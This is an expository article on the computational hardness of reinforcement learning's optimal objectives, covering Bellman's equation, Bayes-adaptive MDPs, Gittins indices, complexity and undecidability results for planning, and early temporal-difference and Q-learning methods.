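# Why reinforcement learning's optimal objectives are intractable, and whether practical agents can still reach human-level intelligence

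## The objectives, and what it means for them to be intractable

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that makes decisions, uses rewards to learn how to act. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total, without being shown the right action. The mathematics goes back to Richard Bellman's work on sequential decisions in the 1950s. Engineers have since used RL to play backgammon and Go, control robots and improve language models.

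Reinforcement learning's optimal objective is easy to write down exactly. But for an agent that does not already know its world, it is too hard to compute, and in its most general form no computer can compute it. Every practical agent therefore optimises something simpler. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and in particular about whether such agents can reach human-level intelligence.

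### States, rewards and policies

At each time step, the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Whoever sets the task chooses the reward. In a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. The actions are pushes to the left or right, and the reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up.

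The usual model of such a world is the Markov decision process (MDP), which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces to Bellman in 1957. An MDP assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it looks, because the state can include anything from the past that still matters. Often, though, the agent cannot see the whole state, and the model is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP). A robot in a maze, for example, sees only the corridor in front of it and has to infer where it is, because many corridors look alike.

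A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for each situation, or a probability for each action. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counted for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives the discount two roles. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even when the task never ends. The discount also makes the agent prefer earlier rewards: at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. One can also interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ would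 last about 20 steps on average. When the task has a fixed and known length, $\gamma$ can be 1.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, where "expected" means averaged over everything that chance might do. In a finite MDP at least one policy has the highest value from every state at once. The values under that optimal policy, written $V^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

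$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The left side is the best expected return available from state $s$. The symbol $\max_a$ means to compute the bracket for every action $a$ and keep the largest result. $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that this action leads to state $s'$. The sum therefore averages the best return available from each possible next state, and $\gamma$ discounts that average by one step. If the values of the next states are known, finding the best return over an endless future requires looking only one step ahead. Those values are unknown too, but each state contributes one equation, so a world with $n$ states gives $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns. Once $V^*$ is known, the best action in any state is whichever one attains the maximum.

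### A world with two states

In state A, the agent has two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in A. "Go" gives a reward of 0 and moves the agent to B, where it has no further choices and receives a reward of 2 at every step forever.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation for B is $V^*(B) = 2 + 0.9\,V^*(B)$, so $V^*(B) = 20$. Going from A is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18$, while staying for ever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$. Staying for one step and then going is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$, so the best policy is to go at once.

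With $\gamma = 0.4$, B is worth $2/0.6 = 3.33$, going is worth 1.33, and staying is worth $1/0.6 = 1.67$, so the best policy is to stay. (The two options tie at $\gamma = 0.5$, where each is worth 2.) The world is the same in both cases, but the best policy differs because the discount is part of the objective. An engineer who lowers the discount to make the computation converge faster may also change which behaviour is best.

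Larger worlds need a procedure, and the oldest is value iteration. It starts with a guess of 0 for the value of every state, computes the right-hand side of Bellman's equation from those guesses, uses the results as new guesses, and repeats. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first sweep gives A a value of 1, from staying, and B a value of 2. In the second sweep, staying in A is worth 1.9 and moving to B is worth 1.8. In the third, staying is worth 2.71 and moving is worth 3.42. Each sweep counts one more step of future reward, and here moving to B becomes the better choice only once three steps are counted. After each sweep, the largest error is at most $\gamma$ times what it was before, so the guesses converge to the true values.

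Computing the optimum for a known MDP takes time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, as *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) notes. But the number of states can be enormous. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$, so a machine that handled a billion states a second would need about three thousand years for a single sweep. A world described by just 67 yes-or-no features can have more states than backgammon, since each new feature doubles the count.

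### Three objectives

Bellman's equation defines the best policy in a known world. A learning agent does not initially know $P$ and $R$, which the equation requires, so it cannot follow that policy from the outset. It therefore needs a different objective.

The Bayesian answer starts from a prior, a probability for each world $M$ that the agent might be in. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return when the average runs over worlds as well as over chance events within each:

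$$\pi_{\text{Bayes}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P_0}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \big] \Big]$$

$P_0$ is the prior, and $\arg\max_\pi$ gives the policy that maximizes the rest of the expression. The policy here takes the agent's whole history as input, so it determines how the agent learns as well as how it acts.

A change to the two-state world shows the difference. Suppose B gives a reward of either 2 a step or nothing, the agent gives the good version a probability of 0.4, and it can walk back from B to A in one step with no reward. The discount factor is 0.9. An agent that plans with the average reward in B, 0.8, never leaves A, and its discounted total is 10. The Bayes-optimal agent goes to B, looks at its first reward there, and comes back if it gets nothing. If B is good, the trip is worth 18. If not, the agent goes three steps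 without reward before it collects rewards in A again, which leaves $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. The average is $0.4 \times 18 + 0.6 \times 7.29 = 11.57$, and the extra 1.57 is the value of finding out whether B is good. RL researchers call the choice between using what the agent knows and learning more the exploration–exploitation tradeoff. Murphy points out that a Bayes-optimal policy settles this tradeoff without a separate rule for exploring.

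What counts as optimal depends on the prior, however. If the probability of a good B is lowered to 0.2, the trip is worth only 9.43, and the Bayes-optimal agent stays in A for ever. Even if B is good, the agent will never find out, although its calculation is correct. That calculation is also far larger than the one for a known world, because the agent has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Murphy calls the resulting version of Bellman's equation computationally intractable.

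Someone still has to choose the prior. The most ambitious choice covers every world that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on simpler programs. AIXI, a formal agent defined by Marcus Hutter, follows the policy that does best on average under this prior, and no program can compute its choices.

### Kinds of hardness

A problem can be intractable in several senses. Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length $n$ of its input. Polynomial growth, such as $n^3$, counts as tractable, while exponential growth, such as $2^n$, does not. At $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million steps and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. The standard complexity classes contain yes-or-no questions, and in RL the question is typically whether any policy achieves an expected return above some threshold.

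- P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- RP contains the questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer with the help of random numbers, never outputting "yes" when the answer is no, and outputting "yes" at least half the time when the answer is yes.
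- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time, where the exponent may itself be a polynomial in $n$.
- A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, whatever time and memory it has.

An intractable problem is one that a computer could solve in principle, but that is proved or widely believed to need more than polynomial time. The complexity classes P, RP, NP, PSPACE and EXP each contain the one before. Theorists have proved that P and EXP differ, so a problem as hard as anything in EXP has no polynomial-time algorithm. Whether P differs from NP is an open question, but nearly everyone in the field believes that it does. AIXI is incomputable, which is worse than intractable because no algorithm can compute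 it even with unlimited time.

Most hardness proofs use a reduction, which is a fast translation of each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "x or not-y or z". If 3-SAT reduces to planning, then a fast planner would give a fast method for 3-SAT, so any reason to doubt that such a method exists is also a reason to doubt that a fast planner does. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it.

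Most of these theorems are worst-case results. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every input, but they don't establish how many inputs are hard or whether hard inputs arise in practice. For example, 3-SAT is NP-hard, yet commercial solvers routinely solve very large instances, though they occasionally get stuck on one.

Many of these results are also conditional. They show that if hypothesis H is true, then problem P has no algorithm that runs in time T(n) (Temper, 2025, *Hardness and The Exponential Time Hypothesis*). The most common hypothesis is P ≠ NP, though theorems about randomized learning algorithms often assume instead that NP ≠ RP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is a stronger assumption that gives sharper bounds. It holds that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$,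 where $n$ is the number of variables.

ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, both with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. By late November there was a simpler argument, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times

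$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, so it eventually falls below $cn$ for every constant $c > 0$. The running time is still far from polynomial, so it doesn't contradict P ≠ NP.

The damage to conditional results is real but limited. A theorem of the form "if ETH, then this problem is hard" is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard, and it gives no reason to think the problem is easy. A faster method for 3-SAT also doesn't carry over to every problem that reduces to 3-SAT, because the translation can enlarge the problem. If an instance of size $n$ becomes a formula with $n^2$ variables, an algorithm slightly better than $2^{n^2}$ may be far worse than trying all $2^n$ possibilities directly. Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that this is why the new algorithm brings no improvement for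 the travelling salesman problem. It brings no practical improvement for 3-SAT either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a threshold far above the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

### Two costs, and two readings of "human level"

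The discussion so far concerns how much computation an agent needs. An agent may also need experience, and a problem can require a great deal of one and little or none of the other. A chess program that has the rules could in principle find the best move without any experience, but the calculation is too large to carry out. Someone choosing between two slot machines with unknown odds has almost nothing to calculate at first, and can learn which is better only by playing them.

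Sample complexity is how much experience an agent needs. A related measure, regret, is how much less reward the agent collects while learning than the best policy for its actual world would collect. For a finite MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions that restarts every $H$ steps, Murphy gives the smallest worst-case regret that any learner can guarantee over $T$ steps as roughly $\sqrt{HSAT}$. The average regret per step therefore falls as experience accumulates, but halving it takes four times as many steps. Regret also grows with the number of states, so with $10^{20}$ of them the guarantee is worthless unless the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

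"Human level" can likewise mean two things. An agent is at human level by performance if it does the range of cognitive tasks that people do, as well as they do them, however much training it needed. It is at human level by learning if it picks up new tasks with about as little experience as people need. A program that beats every human player at a game after the equivalent of a thousand years of practice meets the performance standard for that game but falls far short of the learning standard. People who argue about whether RL can reach human level often have different standards in mind.

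Practical agents cannot compute the Bayes-optimal policy, let alone AIXI's, so they work on smaller problems, explore more crudely and approximate values. The question is whether these simplifications keep them below human level, on either reading of the term. If they do, the next question is whether imitating people, predicting human-made data or building in structure can make up the difference.

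## Learning written as planning, and proved hard (1957 to 2003)

Value iteration is a form of dynamic programming, Bellman's general method for building long plans out of one-step choices. In his book *Dynamic Programming* (1957), he named the method's main weakness the "curse of dimensionality", because each new state variable multiplies the number of states. Dividing each of the four variables of the pole-balancing task into 100 levels gives a table with 100 million entries. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint, so the same division gives $10^{28}$ entries.

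Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which allows $3^{361}$ arrangements, or about $1.7 \times 10^{172}$. In 2016 the computer scientist John Tromp calculated that about $2.1 \times 10^{170}$ of them are legal. At a billion states a second, one sweep of value iteration over the legal positions would take more than $10^{153}$ years. The actual number of states is even larger, because the rules forbid a return to certain earlier positions, so each state has to include some of the game's history.

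### Ignorance as part of the state

Those counts assume that the agent knows the rules of its world. For an agent that has to learn them, Bellman and Robert Kalaba proposed in 1959 to treat learning itself as a planning problem. In their formulation, an action changes both the state of the world and the agent's internal model of how the world works. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) calls this the earliest version of Bayesian RL. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum reached a similar idea in 1960 through work on controlling machinery. The signal that steers an unfamiliar machine also tests how the machine responds, and he called the problem of doing both well "dual control". In 1967 J. J. Martin worked out the mathematics for Markov processes with unknown transition probabilities. Michael Duff called the resulting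 model a Bayes-adaptive MDP in his 2002 doctoral thesis.

The model enlarges the state. Where an ordinary MDP has a state $s$, the Bayes-adaptive MDP has a pair $(s, b)$, in which $b$ is the belief state, the agent's probability for each world $M$ that it might be in. The agent does not know the true chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$, but it can average that chance over the worlds:

$$\Pr(s' \mid s, b, a) = \sum_M b(M)\, P_M(s' \mid s, a)$$

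Once the agent sees $s'$, Bayes' rule determines its new belief $b'$. So the agent knows the rules of the enlarged world exactly, even though it does not know the rules of the original one, and Bellman's equation applies. Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006), in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,b,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, V^*(s',b')\big]$$

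They compare this with the equation for an agent that only exploits what it knows. The only difference is that the exploiting agent's equation has $b$ on the right where this one has $b'$. That agent updates its belief after every step, but it plans as if its belief will stay the same.

### Two pulls on two slot machines

Suppose a player has two pulls to divide between two slot machines, each of which pays either 1 or nothing. The left machine has a known 0.55 chance of paying. The right machine's chance is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so its average is 0.5. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses on the right machine, that average becomes $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$, so one win raises it to 2/3 and one loss lowers it to 1/3.

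Playing the left machine twice is worth 1.10. If the player tries the right machine first, that pull is worth 0.5. Half the time it wins, and the player stays for a second pull worth 0.667. The rest of the time the player switches to the left machine, for 0.55. The total is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.667 + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 1.108$$

So the best first pull is on the machine with the lower average. An agent that planned with $b$ instead of $b'$ would never pull that machine.

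The margin is small and depends on how long the player can use what it learns. With two pulls, trying the right machine first is better only if the left machine's chance is below 5/9, or about 0.556. With three pulls, the limit rises to 13/22, or about 0.591, because the player can then use a lucky discovery for two more pulls.

### How beliefs multiply

The order of the wins and losses makes no difference to these averages. The player can therefore keep two counters for each machine, and learning consists of adding 1 to one of them. Guez, Silver and Dayan, in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, point out that such counts can replace the full history in any Bayes-adaptive MDP whose states the agent can see. The saving is large. A hundred pulls on two unknown machines have $4^{100}$ possible histories, about $10^{60}$, but far fewer sets of counts.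 With $k$ unknown machines after $t$ pulls, the number of belief states is the number of ways to divide $t$ pulls among $2k$ counters:

$$\binom{t+2k-1}{2k-1}$$

For $k = 2$ and $t = 100$ this is 176,851, which a laptop can handle. For a fixed number of machines, the number of belief states grows only polynomially with $t$, but it grows much faster as machines are added. At $t = 100$, three machines have about 97 million belief states and ten have about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

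In a world with more than one state, an agent needs a counter for every combination of state, action and next state. Ten states and four actions need 400 counters, where two slot machines needed four. Poupart and colleagues showed that the exact value function for such worlds is the largest of a set of polynomials in the unknown probabilities. But each extra step of planning multiplies the number of terms in each polynomial by about the number of states, so the formula grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

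Rounding an agent's beliefs makes planning only a little easier. Arumugam and Singh analyse an agent that has a finite list of candidate worlds and rounds the probabilities it assigns to them. With twenty candidate worlds and probabilities in steps of one tenth, the agent still has 20 million possible beliefs, and the planner has to consider each of them together with every state of the world.

### The Gittins index

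One family of learning problems escapes this growth. Researchers call a choice among slot machines a multi-armed bandit, and in the terms of an MDP it is a world with a single state. In the 1970s the British statistician John Gittins showed that a Bayes-optimal player needs only one number for each machine, provided that the machines are independent and play goes on for ever with a constant discount. The player computes this number, the Gittins index, from the machine's own record, and always pulls the machine with the highest index:

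$$\text{index} = \max_{\tau \geq 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\big]}$$

Here $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop, which may depend on the results so far. The index is the best average reward per discounted step that the player could get by playing only this machine and choosing when to quit. The freedom to quit makes an uncertain machine attractive. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a uniform prior, an untried machine has an average chance of reward of 0.5 but an index of about 0.70. The player should therefore try it before any machine whose chance of reward is known to be below 0.70.

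With ten machines, there are then ten small problems to solve instead of one enormous one. A machine can have only 5,151 different records up to its hundredth pull, and one table of indices for those records works for any number of machines with the same prior. Guez and colleagues used Gittins indices to check their approximate planner because they could compute the true optimum for bandits.

The theorem does not extend to MDPs, because it requires every machine the player leaves alone to stay unchanged and available. In an MDP, an action also moves the agent, which changes what it can try next. For example, the agent in the two-state world with an uncertain B has to leave A, and give up the reward there, to sample B's reward. How much it gives up depends on the reward in A and how quickly it can return, so no number computed from B's record alone can account for this loss.

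### Hidden states and quantified formulas

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, gave strong reason to think that no cleverer method would avoid the explosion of belief states found in one way of doing the calculation. They classified planning problems by completeness. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it.

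When the agent sees the whole state and the input lists the states one by one, finding the best policy is P-complete. Polynomial-time algorithms exist, but most likely none that gains much from a large number of processors working in parallel. That "most likely" depends on an unproved assumption, namely that some problems in P resist such division of labour. (If nothing in the world is random, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed, parallel algorithms are very fast.)

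For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the polynomial bound also requires that number to be modest. A billion takes only ten digits to write, so a method whose running time grows with the number of steps is exponential in the length of the input. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 proof by Balaji and colleagues that planning for a fixed number of steps is EXP-hard when the rules stay the same throughout. Since P ≠ EXP is a theorem, the intractability of this case doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

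When part of the state is hidden, planning is PSPACE-complete even if the task is short. It belongs to PSPACE because an algorithm can work through the tree of possible actions and observations one branch at a time and store only the current branch. To prove that it is as hard as anything else in PSPACE, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis translated quantified Boolean formulas into POMDPs. An example of such a formula is

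$$\forall x\, \exists y\; (x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y)$$

It asserts that for every value of $x$, true or false, there is a value of $y$ that satisfies both clauses, "x or y" and "not-x or not-y". The assertion is true, because $y$ can always be the opposite of $x$. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula of this kind is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. In outline, the translation works as follows:

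1. Chance picks one of the formula's $m$ clauses, each with probability $1/m$. The agent does not see which.
2. The run passes through the variables in the order of the formula. For a "there is" variable, the agent's action sets the value. For a "for every" variable, chance sets the value and the agent sees it.
3. A hidden part of the state records the clause, and whether any value so far has satisfied it.
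4. At the end the agent receives a reward of 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it is not.

The POMDP needs only a few states for each pair of a clause and a variable, so the translation is fast. Because the agent does not know which clause counts, it can expect the full reward of 1 only if its choices satisfy every clause, whatever values chance sets. A policy that does this exists exactly when the formula is true. In the example, the agent looks at $x$, sets $y$ to the opposite and always earns 1. If the two quantifiers change places, the formula is true only if a single value of $y$ works for both values of $x$, and none does. The agent then has to set $y$ before it sees $x$, and can expect at most 0.75. Any algorithm that computes the best expected reward therefore determines whether the formula is true.

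The same construction applies to learning. The clause never changes during a run, so an agent that does not know the clause does not know which of $m$ worlds it is in. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP the agent would also see whether its clause is already satisfied, but this does not make the problem easier, because until the clause is satisfied the agent still needs values that work for every clause that remains possible. Computing a Bayes-optimal policy is therefore PSPACE-hard even when the agent has a complete description of each of its $m$ candidate worlds. In 1999 Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that bandit problems are also PSPACE-hard if the machines the player leaves alone can change.

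These results imply intractability only if P ≠ PSPACE, which nobody has proved. This assumption is weaker than P ≠ NP, which implies it, and it can hold even if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false.

Planning remains hard even when a nearly optimal policy is enough. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the best value within a fixed percentage only if P = PSPACE. The construction above does not prove this, because a false formula with many variables may reduce the agent's reward by only a tiny fraction, which a rough estimate would miss. The paper instead used a method that Adi Shamir published in 1992, which turns any question in PSPACE into a game against chance that a good player wins either almost always or almost never, so even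 a crude estimate of the best value answers the question. The paper also showed that for agents without memory, which choose each action from the current observation alone, a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a policy at least as good as the average one exists only if P = NP.

More information can also make planning harder. Pla and colleagues study agents that see in advance where their actions would lead. A driver with live traffic data has some of this foresight. If the agent sees one step ahead, a polynomial-time algorithm can plan optimally. If it sees two or more steps ahead, the problem is NP-hard, so it is intractable if P ≠ NP.

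### Worlds described by variables

These results measure difficulty relative to the length of a list of all the states, but nobody could write down such a list for Go. People instead describe large worlds by variables and rules for how the variables change. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* gives the example of building a sand castle, with one yes-or-no variable for the moat and another for the castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is not, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time. Two variables make only four states, but with more variables the list of states soon becomes far longer than the rules.

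When the input consists of such rules, deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability is EXP-complete, a result that Littman and colleagues credit to their earlier papers of 1996 and 1997. Since P ≠ EXP has been proved, every correct method must take more than polynomial time on some inputs, so the curse of dimensionality is not just a fault of Bellman's tables. Lusena and colleagues showed that approximating the best value to within a fixed amount is also EXP-hard.

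If the plan has to finish within a polynomial number of steps, the problem is only PSPACE-complete, so its intractability again depends on the unproven assumption that P ≠ PSPACE. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) sorts many planning problems into those that are probably intractable and those that are provably intractable.

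Part of the difficulty is that the best plan may be exponentially long. Littman and colleagues therefore also studied plans short enough to write down, the simplest being a fixed list of actions. Deciding whether a good list exists is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Guessing a list is easy, but checking it is hard because it requires computing how often the list succeeds across all possible chance outcomes. Short plans are easier to find than long ones in theory, but finding them is still intractable if P ≠ NP.

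### Plans with no time limit

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that, without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. The proof relies on no unproved assumption. The result holds even for an agent that observes nothing, whose plan is just a list of actions.

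For such a blind agent, the question is the same as an older one about probabilistic finite automata, machines that move at random between a finite number of internal states in response to input symbols. The older question is whether any input makes the machine finish in an accepting state with more than a given probability. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, traces three proofs that this question is undecidable, the first by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969. Madani, Hanks and Condon built on the third, which Condon and Richard Lipton sketched in 1989.

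A shorter argument starts from Post's correspondence problem. The input is a list of word pairs, and the question is whether some sequence of pairs spells the same string with its left-hand words as with its right-hand words. With the pairs (a, ab) and (bc, c), taking the first and then the second spells "abc" both ways. No algorithm solves this problem for every list, because the shortest solution can be longer than any limit that a program could compute in advance. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, makes each pair an action. He codes the two growing strings $v$ and $w$ as digits and reads them as the decimals $0.v$ and $0.w$, which the automaton stores in its probabilities. The chance of success exceeds the threshold exactly when

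$$\frac{10^{-2|v|}}{99} - (0.v - 0.w)^2 > 0$$

where $|v|$ is the number of digits in $v$. If the strings match, the squared difference is zero and the tiny first term makes the expression positive. If they differ anywhere, Rote's coding ensures that the squared difference is larger than the first term. Seven states are enough. The world is small, but the belief state is a list of exact probabilities, and their digits can store a string of any length.

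Rote also derives a version in which either some list of actions succeeds almost certainly or every list almost certainly fails. No algorithm can always tell which, so the result does not depend on negligible differences in probability.

Discounting makes it possible to approximate the best value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 88 steps is worth less than 0.001 in total, so searching 88 steps ahead is enough to compute the best value to within 0.001. Whether the value exceeds an exact threshold is still undecidable. Direct search is also infeasible, because with two actions and two possible observations at each step, the tree has about $10^{53}$ branches. The undecidability proof does not apply directly to learning, because it needs a hidden state that keeps changing, while the unknown rules in a Bayes-adaptive MDP stay fixed.

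### Several agents

Robots that play football as a team share one reward, but each sees only its own part of the field. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for such a team is NEXP-complete when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof checkable in exponential time. Two agents are enough, and the result holds even if their combined observations reveal the whole state. With the same limit on steps, a single agent's problem is in PSPACE.

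The proof starts from a puzzle about covering an $n \times n$ board with tiles, under rules about which types of tile may touch. The input gives $n$ in digits, so a 101-digit number can describe a board with at least $10^{200}$ squares. In the corresponding planning problem, two agents each learn the location of one randomly chosen square and name a tile for it, without knowing the other's square or tile. They lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square, or name tiles that may not touch for neighbouring squares. They can avoid a loss on every draw only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board, so a policy that never loses reward exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

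Storing both locations in the state would require exponentially many states, so Bernstein and colleagues make the agents repeat their locations bit by bit at the end. The state stores only one bit of each location. The agents do not know which bit is stored, so they cannot safely misreport any of them.

P ≠ NEXP is a theorem, so this problem is also provably intractable. Bernstein and colleagues add that solving it takes more than exponential time if EXP ≠ NEXP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

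### What the proofs leave open

J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go on an $n \times n$ board is EXP-complete under Japanese rules. Results like this describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so they don't give a running time for a fixed size, such as the $19 \times 19$ board people play on. The theorem also concerns perfect play, and a program can beat people without playing perfectly.

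As with 3-SAT, the hard cases may also be unlike the ones that engineers meet. Lusena and colleagues note that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs. Some of the easier cases have a recognisable structure. In one maze that researchers use as a test, the agent needs a single bit of memory to act optimally. In 1996 Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko found a way to approximate the best policy when only a fixed number of states can produce the same observation.

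For learning problems, Arumugam and Singh propose to measure difficulty by the "information horizon", the number of steps after which the agent is certain to know which world it is in, whatever policy it follows. If any first action reveals the world, the agent can solve the candidate worlds one at a time as ordinary MDPs, and planning is easy however long the task lasts. If some policies never reveal the world, the information horizon gives no reduction in the planning required. Designers of approximate Bayesian planners have used other shortcuts for these problems, such as sampling a few possible worlds instead of considering them all.

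## The simplifications that let agents run (1983 to 2012)

In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson described a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart without being given the physics. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track. The program divided the possible values of the four state variables into 162 boxes. For each box it stored a tendency to push left or right and a prediction of how soon failure would come. It had no prior, did no planning and never summed over possible next states. Over the next three decades, researchers worked out what such shortcuts compute and which guarantees an agent gives up by using them.

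### Learning from single steps

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities and has to sweep through every state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces the average over all possible next states with the one state that the agent actually reached. For an agent that follows a fixed policy, the rule after each step is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

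Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new state. The step size $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. The term in brackets is the TD error, the difference between the prediction made in $s$ and the better-informed prediction available one step later. An update takes the same time whether the world has a hundred states or $10^{20}$.

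*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates the idea with a forecaster who predicts all week whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises its prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is in, while the prediction from a conventional method is updated only once Saturday's weather is known.

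Sutton argues that learning from a later estimate can be better than learning from the final outcome. Suppose a player has found that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game an unfamiliar position leads to it, but the player still wins. If the unfamiliar position starts with an estimated winning chance of 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, learning from the result raises the estimate to 0.55, while TD learning lowers it to 0.46. Sutton considers the lower estimate the better inference because the good luck came after the bad position. TD learning can do worse if the bad position always wins when the unfamiliar one comes before it, but then the bad position leaves out something that affects the result, so it isn't a full state in the MDP sense.

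Sutton tested this on a walker that starts in the middle of a row of seven places and steps left or right at random until it reaches an end. The task was to predict, from each place, the chance of finishing on the right. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the methods went through the same ten walks repeatedly, learning only from the next prediction gave the smallest error, and learning only from final outcomes gave the largest. With a single pass, a mixture of the two did best, because learning only from the next prediction moves information about an outcome back by just one place per walk. Sutton also gave the first proof that a TD method converges, showing that for small enough step sizes its predictions approach the correct ones on average.

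TD learning in this form evaluates a policy but doesn't improve it. Christopher Watkins's Q-learning, from his 1989 doctoral thesis, learns a value for each action in each state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

$Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Because of the maximum, the agent can learn the optimal values while behaving in some other way, such as trying actions at random.

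Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that these estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1. The theorem requires a finite MDP with bounded rewards and a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each entry, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit meets this last condition, but a constant step size doesn't.

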